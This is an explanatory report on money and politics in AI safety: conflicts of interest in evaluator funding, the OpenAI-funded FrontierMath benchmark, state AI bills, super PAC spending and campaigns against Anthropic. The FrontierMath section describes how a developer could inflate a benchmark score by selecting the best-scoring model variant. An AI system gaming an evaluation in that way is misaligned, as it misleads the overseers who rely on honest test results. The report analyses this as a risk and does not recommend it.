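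Anthropic's early investors had paid for much of the field by the end of 2026, but the company's leaders had not paid for most of it. Anthropic's founders and staff could become the biggest donors as soon as 2027.

### How money influences work without instructions

Donors rarely need to tell a charity what to conclude, because they can choose one that already agrees with them. Suppose there are ten charities with ten staff each. Five want to work with AI companies and five want to stop them. Donors prefer the cooperative charities, which grow by 40% a year, while the others grow by 5%. After five years the cooperative charities have about 270 staff and the others about 64. The cooperative charities' share of staff has risen from 50% to 81%, although nobody has changed their mind or written anything dishonest.

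Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, and Moskovitz says that he and Tuna get no personal benefit from their Anthropic shares. A funder might also refuse because it doubts that street protests work. The refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

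Coefficient has funded some of Anthropic's critics, including the Center for AI Safety. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation and disclosed the connection. This is fairly good evidence that Coefficient doesn't simply punish criticism of Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of how Coefficient treats groups that want AI development to stop, because they threaten the value of the shares more than a critical newsletter does. Transformer expects PauseAI and MIRI to get little of the new money from Anthropic's staff.

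Charities can also censor themselves in the hope of a future grant. For example, a group might think it has a 30% chance of getting $5 million from an Anthropic founder, and guess that signing a harsh public letter about the company would cut that chance to 20%. Signing would then cost it $500,000 in expected income. The group would stay quiet because of this guess, even though the founder might admire its honesty.

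This kind of pressure can start before any money arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a team at SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that small gifts would be more valuable before Anthropic's listing than after it, because of a wave of donations from the company's staff. Charities and donors have been discussing the expected money ever since. SecureBio also reviews Anthropic's work on biological risks, so it can be both a judge of the company and a likely beneficiary of its staff's donations.

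Anthropic's policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the policy's third version, has acknowledged that the company's employees could be "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares but hopes employees will donate some complies with the wording of the rule but does not fully serve its purpose.

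Self-censorship is hard to measure because nobody can count the letters that people decided not to sign. The Center for AI Safety's evidence for it is that Anthropic gets relatively little criticism from safety groups, but the Center also mentions another explanation, that many of these groups think Anthropic is the most responsible developer.

Donors sometimes set conditions, and the public may not hear of them. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a social welfare organisation that supports AI safety rules. News outlets assumed the money would pay for election advertising. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic had barred the group from spending the money on federal elections, but neither side mentioned this until Transformer asked. Until then, Public First Action appeared to have a much bigger election budget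 than it had.

### Evidence from drug research

The best evidence on whether a sponsor's money affects research comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, a charity that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways.

Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, one would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find that it worked and about 67 to reach a favourable conclusion. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often.

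The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and slightly better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. If the money caused the difference, it must have done so mainly through choices those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of the old one. Similarly, an AI evaluator could run every test honestly and still mislead people by testing for the dangers a model is least likely to have.

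The comparison has limits. Drug companies may pay mostly for trials of products they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results even without bias. They also sponsor studies of their own products, whereas most donors to AI safety give general support and don't choose the tests. Drug company sponsorship therefore looks most like Accenture's contract with Anthropic and least like a foundation's grant to METR. The review makes it reasonable to expect some bias when a developer pays for its own evaluation, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

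### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems it had commissioned from mathematicians, without disclosing that OpenAI had funded the work. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

That same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them along with their solutions. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing this until around the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying or who would have access.

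After some contributors complained, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, apologised in January 2025. He wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to inform them. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. But a developer can benefit from access to a test without training a model on it, by trying several versions of the model, or several ways of running it, and keeping the one that scores best. The score then rises by more than the model's ability to solve mathematics it hasn't seen.

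Epoch decided to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI to check for inflated scores. If those problems were as hard as the rest, a model that solved 25% of the benchmark should solve 12 or 13 of them. If it solved only five, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true rate of 25% would do that badly less than 1% of the time. Solving nine would be only weak evidence of inflation, because the same model would do that badly about one time in six. A set of 50 problems can therefore reveal a badly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one.

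The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap doesn't prove that the earlier score was false, because the released model was different, OpenAI had probably used more computing power for its own test, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

Epoch's secrecy about its funding did more damage than the funding itself. If Epoch had named OpenAI as its sponsor from the start, mathematicians could have considered that when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have treated the December score with caution. But OpenAI would still have been able to see the problems, because Epoch had given it access in return for the money.

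### Refusing company money

METR goes further than disclosure by taking no money from AI companies. Its *Why donate?* says that it also cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". An earlier rule seems to have been looser. In an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as senior decision-makers did not contribute and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

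The stricter rule matters much more now that Anthropic's staff have billions of dollars to give away. It means METR turns down money from some of the people most likely to support it, even though Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, especially because AI companies pay so much. METR has still raised money well so far, announcing $71 million of new commitments over six months in 2026. Protos doubles this to get $142 million a year, but donors often commit money for several years at once, so METR's annual income may be much lower.

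Refusing money from AI companies makes METR more independent of donors with a stake in its results, but it still depends on the companies for access to their models, which it accepts for free. Free access is a weaker temptation than cash because it can't pay salaries or make anyone rich. But if a company withdrew it, METR would have to buy the same access or run fewer tests, and nobody can buy access to an unreleased model.

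The rule also covers employees but not investors, and David Sacks has criticised METR's ties to both. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made a similar criticism at greater length in September. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, which in turn support METR, and that Anthropic's evaluator therefore depends on Anthropic's wealth. His post drew nearly five million views. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that they had not gone to Coefficient.

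Protos did not verify Bass's claims, and METR does not name Coefficient or Good Ventures among its donors. They could still have contributed, because METR's list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors it doesn't identify. METR does name Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so money from two of Anthropic's early investors supports it more directly than Bass's chain of foundations would. Sacks is right that the ties to investors exist, but that doesn't show they have softened METR's judgments. The best evidence against this is METR's public disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.

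Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the "follow the money" attack on AI safety groups because they want AI left unregulated. Johnston has his own interest in the dispute, since he founded a group that campaigns against AI companies, and he accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism. His argument explains why the accusation spread so fast, but it doesn't establish whether the accusation is true.

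Rules about money also don't cover friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges (2026) compares this with the rules for accountants in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic by that standard. METR could move to another building, but it will be hard to find experts who don't know one another in a field of about 1,100 people.

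### Spreading the risk

Other groups try to protect themselves by having many donors. A charity that gets 60% of its budget from one donor can hardly survive losing that donor, while one with ten equal donors can lose any one of them and cut its spending by a tenth. This works only if the donors are likely to leave for different reasons. If all ten hold Anthropic shares, a fall in the share price could hurt them all at once, and a report that threatened the company would give them all the same reason to be annoyed.

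Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also finds the same people at several members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. One METR board member was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. The head of a third, Guidelight, used to work for OpenAI and then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman traces much of this network to effective altruist money, though he allows for exceptions. These connections make agreement among the twelve weaker evidence than agreement among twelve separately funded groups would be, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

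Bollinger and colleagues rank sustained funding from outside the industry as the most valuable structural step towards independent monitoring of AI. Such funding is hard to arrange now that so much philanthropic money comes from AI shares. Older foundations such as Pew and Packard can supply some of it. Governments can supply more, and METR already receives support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. But officials who want AI companies to invest in their country have reason to prefer reassuring results.

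## Lobbying, legislation and elections

Most groups in this field can only ask developers to behave well, so several have learned to push for laws that would require it. They draft bills, find legislators to introduce them and lobby for votes. The companies have far more money for lobbying. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Meta spent $5.8 million on it in the third quarter of 2025 and Nvidia spent $1.9 million. The 501(h) limit on a charity's lobbying spending is $1 million a year.

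### California's SB 1047

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means it helps write the text and leads the campaign while a legislator introduces it. Three nonprofits sponsored Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode, one of the groups OpenAI later subpoenaed.

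The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

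Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. So did Nancy Pelosi, whose seat in Congress Wiener won two years later. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate frontier AI. Developers who let anyone download their models were worried because they can't shut down other people's copies or stop people from retraining them.

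Wiener compromised by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, dropping a proposed state agency, and restricting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for the last change, and later wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in August.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, so a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. His point about small models is true, but it is an argument for a wider law. It probably didn't decide the veto, because exactly a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

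### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. They recommended making developers disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener based Senate Bill 53 on that advice. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, this time with another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project.

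| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Yes | Yes, and follow it | Yes, and follow it |
| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
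| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped its requirements that developers be able to shut down their models and withhold dangerous ones. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, as SB 1047 would have done. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company that spends $1 billion on computing for one model, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, compared with $100 million under SB 1047.

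California's SB 53 makes a company's voluntary safety policy enforceable, but the company still writes the policy and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic was still able to drop its promise to pause. A more useful provision requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, since the attack on Hugging Face began with such use.

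Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, so the groups that lobbied for it now have to persuade him to do so. The law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* relays a complaint from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, about xAI's release of Grok 4.5. The article adds that it is hard to imagine a case that would trigger enforcement if this one can't.

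### New York and Brussels

The RAISE Act was narrowed in a similar way. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes steered it through New York's legislature in June 2025. That version forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, like California's governor, was willing to sign a disclosure law but not a ban on unsafe releases. She signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

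The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety advocates working within regulatory bodies with getting requirements for transparency and adversarial testing into the Act. It calls such successes fragile because the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the law.

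Independent experts, some of them from nonprofits, wrote the code, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center in Berlin vice-chaired two of the working groups, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one. This gave AI safety groups more direct influence over the text than the sponsor of a bill has in California, where the governor can veto it.

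Rights groups did less well. They wanted the code to require every developer to assess risks such as discrimination. The final version, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories have more discretion over other risks. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that the big developers had also had their own workshops with the drafters. Meta still refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

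### Why a developer might support a safety law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes Anthropic as supporting the stricter state laws in California and New York, and OpenAI as wanting only the federal government to regulate AI. Companies can also disagree about what a federal law should contain. According to Senator Cynthia Lummis, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed with her about a bill that would protect AI companies from some lawsuits.

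In October 2025, David Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would hurt its competitors. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) rejects the charge. Albergotti, who has long experience of corporate spin, judges that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks this makes the company hypocritical, since it is building what it warns about.

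Sincerity and self-interest are hard to separate here because either could lead Anthropic to support SB 53. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law required little new from it and obliged its rivals to publish one too. A company that feared a race would want that. The $500 million revenue threshold counts somewhat against Sacks's argument, because rules meant to protect established firms usually burden small newcomers, and SB 53 exempts them from most of its requirements. SB 1047 is a better test of motive, since it could have stopped Anthropic's releases. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and then gave the bill lukewarm support, which fits a company that wants regulation but doesn't want it to be too burdensome.

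Nonprofits benefit from a developer's support because it undermines the claim that nobody could comply with the bill, but that support also makes Sacks' accusation easier to repeat.

### Two networks of political money

Companies and their investors also responded by funding super PACs to try to change who sits in Congress. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and supports light federal rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC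 launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

The model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. If legislators expect many attack ads for sponsoring a safety bill, most won't sponsor one, so the super PAC needs to attack only a few.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First in response, to support candidates who want AI regulated. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, the network's social welfare organisation, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic prohibited the use of its first $20 million in federal elections. That restriction matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for issue advertising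 frees other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million personally.

Transformer reported in summer 2026 that Public First had supported a Colorado Democrat through a political committee focused on Latino voters, which hid the AI connection. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic, in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, that he would rather none of these committees existed, but that if they must exist, he prefers some of the money to support regulation.

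### The races

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. An early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Bores had been far from the front of a crowded field, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that becoming the industry's first enemy had boosted his campaign. Bores eventually lost, although Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent against him.

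Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. Leading the Future had spent over $8 million opposing one supporter of the law, and another supporter won. The group could still count the result as a warning to legislators elsewhere.

The table lists the most informative races, with figures from Stan; NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

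| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores came second |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from two committees linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points |
| San Francisco, House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting Wiener | Wiener won |
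| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | More than $1.6 million from Public First for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Montana, House | About $590,000 from Leading the Future's Republican arm for Aaron Flint; a pro-regulation group, Guardrails Alliance, opposed him | Flint lost |
| Florida, governor | More than $2 million from Leading the Future for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but came out in favour of state AI rules |

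Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the whole cycle, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won when NDTV Profit counted. Public First put its spending at more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. A tracker that Stan cites lists only $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups' own totals probably include state races, gifts to other committees and other costs that the tracker leaves out.

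Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so its 85% success rate, compared with Public First's 59%, is weak evidence of influence. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

All six candidates backed by Tomorrow Together, a smaller committee that supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won their races, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. If each had a 90% chance of winning without the committee's help, all six would win 53% of the time even if that help had no effect. Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, so a group could easily have found six such candidates.

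The industry's side lost some donors. Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff protested over the Bores race, and the network's only named Democratic funder, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million. But a safety law has to pass both chambers and get past the president, and an opponent needs to block it at only one of these stages, so even modest access to legislators can greatly help a group that mainly wants to prevent laws.

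### What voters were deciding

An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. In another poll, cited by the Center for AI Safety, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living, the war in Iran and immigration enforcement. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing against Republicans.

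The clearest result was on data centres. Voters backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 local and state ballot questions for which the Center for AI Safety had complete counts. But campaigns against data centres have mostly been about noise, the environment and electricity bills, which are good reasons to oppose one nearby even for a voter who has never heard of loss of control. The Center says it is difficult to judge how much catastrophic risks affected the vote. Its caution is more believable because it would gain from presenting the election as a vote about those risks.

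The races the super PACs spent on are poor evidence too, because their ads seldom mentioned AI. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that the groups usually told Democrats that a candidate would stand up to Trump and told Republicans that Trump had endorsed the candidate. In one ad, an AI-funded group praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. Even in the Bores race, where AI was a central issue, voters chose between two supporters of the same safety law.

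The results do show that a legislator can write a strict AI law and still get elected. Wiener did, and so did Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who made his support for state AI regulation central to his campaign. This matters because the deterrence strategy depends on legislators believing that writing such a law will lose them elections.

### Whether to trade away state laws

Federal preemption would let a single act of Congress override SB 53, the RAISE Act and future state AI laws. The industry has sought it since at least summer 2025, when a proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1. A broad alliance, including child-safety groups, unions, AI safety groups and right-wing populists, had opposed the moratorium.

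That October, the policy writer Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, urged safety advocates to leave the alliance and accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI. Leicht argued that the safety groups' bargaining position would only get worse, because industry super PACs were arriving and worries about children and jobs would overshadow worries about catastrophe as AI became a bigger political issue.

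Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that the threat from super PACs was exaggerated, since there is little evidence that Fairshake's money had decided elections. He also doubted that a deal could pass. It would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, Democrats would want exemptions for issues such as child safety, and each exemption would lose Republican votes. He thought abandoning the alliance would confirm the suspicion that AI safety groups are secretly close to industry, and leave those groups without allies in the next fight. He preferred a narrower trade, in which Congress would override state laws only on the frontier safety issues that the federal law covered.

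In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, proposed a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes it as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, with stronger enforcement and more money for the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. This sounds closer to Hashim's trade than to the one Leicht and Ball first proposed, although much depends on how many state laws the final wording would override.

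Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, rejected the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias, but he doesn't think it would have passed anyway. He objects that the next politician who cares about AI safety and is willing to compromise now has reason to expect an attack from safety groups.

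He also concedes that the group's strategy is reasonable. The group expects public concern to bring a better offer later, and it needs allies who would never give up state powers for rules about catastrophic risk alone. Waiting for a law twice as strong is the better choice if that law has more than an even chance of passing, and the state laws stay in force in the meantime. Waiting is less attractive to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a year or two, because a stronger law in 2029 might come too late.

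The election supported Hashim's argument. Leicht had predicted in 2025 that the safety groups' position would weaken, but a year later voters were more hostile to AI, the industry's spending had achieved little, and politicians who wrote state AI laws had been elected to Congress. The groups still have no federal law. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, by 80,000 Hours' count. If they all voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

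80,000 Hours therefore expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft, and perhaps whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting. Congress could attach some of these to bills it has to pass. Whistleblower protections and incident reporting would extend parts of SB 53 nationwide, and advocates could support them without agreeing to override any state laws.

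## Company ratings, public campaigns and lawsuits

Groups that cannot get a law through Congress can still grade AI developers, campaign against them or sue them. None of these methods depends on access that a company could withdraw.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded leading AI developers in its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The 2025 editions covered six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety here means having a credible plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The institute divides the domains into more than 30 indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models before release and whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy.

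The institute's staff gather evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports, and send the companies a questionnaire. Outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain. Most of the experts have been academics, but the founder of Encode, which co-sponsored California's safety bills, has also been a reviewer. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them across reviewers and domains.

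The first three editions produced these overall grades:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

Most grades rose, but the institute changed its indicators and some of its reviewers between editions, so the rise may partly reflect those changes. In both 2025 editions, no company got better than a D for existential safety. An overall grade can hide this. A company with five Bs and a D for existential safety would average 2.67, a C+ on the index's scale, even though the D concerns the danger the institute worries about most.

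Companies can also improve their grades just by publishing more. If a company raised its information-sharing grade from D to B and changed nothing else, its average would rise by a third of a point, enough to turn a C into a C+. The gain would probably be larger, because reviewers can credit only what they can see. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing looks much like one that does no testing. Rewarding disclosure is still useful, because outsiders can't find the gaps in an unpublished policy.

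The choice of questions affects the ranking too. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates only how companies manage risk, put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. That same month the Future of Life Institute graded a wider range of topics and put Meta well behind Google DeepMind.

There is little evidence that the grades change what companies do. Anthropic ranked first or joint first in all three editions of the index, and it dropped its promise to pause less than three months after the third. Ratings work better when customers act on them. After Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Diners could see the grade at the door and eat somewhere else. Few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's plan for superintelligence, so the index probably won't have a similar effect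 unless large customers or insurers demand a minimum grade.

### Four campaigns

Since 2023, campaigners have moved from a statement that the heads of AI companies were happy to sign to one that attacks a company by name:

| Campaign | Demand | Who backed it | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More than 350 people at launch, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The European Commission's president quoted it in her annual policy speech |
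| Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban its development until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | Publicity, but no ban in the United States or China |
| Team Human, October 2026 | Slow AI development worldwide through international agreements | Online creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers | None visible by early December |
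| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | 92 people on the first day | Wide press coverage, but no visible effect on investors |

The 2023 statement was a single sentence that called for no specific action, so an executive could sign it and still train larger models. That made it easy to support, and it gave politicians a respectable way to talk about extinction, which had sounded eccentric until then. The 2025 statement called for something that would cost developers a great deal, and none of the three company heads who had signed in 2023 signed it.

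The Team Human campaign tried to reach people who don't read open letters. Online creators posted videos and asked their followers to sign a call for a slowdown. The Center for AI Safety, which supported the campaign, planned to deliver the signatures to legislators. The figure of 300 million subscribers overstates the campaign's reach, because it counts a person who follows three of the creators three times, and most subscribers won't watch any given video. The signatures will matter more if the campaign can sort them by electoral district, since legislators mostly care about their own voters.

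### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the statement's three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, while presenting it to investors as an advantage; that it weakened its safety policy; and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

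*The MisAnthropic Statement* lists a very mixed group of people, including the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, Nate Soares of MIRI, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the novelist Joanne Harris, a former prime minister of Nepal, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. It also lists David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, two experts who have graded companies for the AI Safety Index. Their inclusion is consistent with that work, because a company can get the highest grade in the index and still not be safe.

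The signatories' accusation that Anthropic lobbies for "self-serving regulation" probably helped to hold this coalition together. Someone like Verdon can read it as David Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors. The Center for AI Safety means nearly the opposite, that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Both accusations could be true of different bills, but people who sign for opposite reasons will not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

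The charge about self-improvement is well supported. Mint reports that Anthropic's filing for its share offering described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The evidence for the lobbying charge is mixed, because Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047 but later endorsed SB 53.

The signatories also write that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them, but it announced the largest change, the end of its promise to pause, in a public post. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described that change at the time as the removal of "a core safety commitment". The word "quietly" fits earlier revisions better. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, an essay claims that Anthropic had dropped, without openly saying so, commitments to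 plan for pauses and to guard against some insider threats.

Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement makes an accusation about Anthropic's conduct. It does not report a technical test of the company's models or offer evidence that Claude is more dangerous than its competitors. The organisers singled out Anthropic because, in their view, it alone presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to gain an advantage.

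Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The appeal does not seem to have deterred them. Anthropic's value rose from about $1.5 trillion at the offer price to $1.75 trillion after a day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The press was already reporting the offer price on the day the statement came out, so it was too late to affect the price much and was better timed to get press coverage than to influence investors.

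### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record on the day of the listing without answering the signatories directly. He said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Los Angeles Times quotes a more specific promise, that Anthropic will "pace the training and deployment" of its systems for as long as it takes to be confident they are safe.

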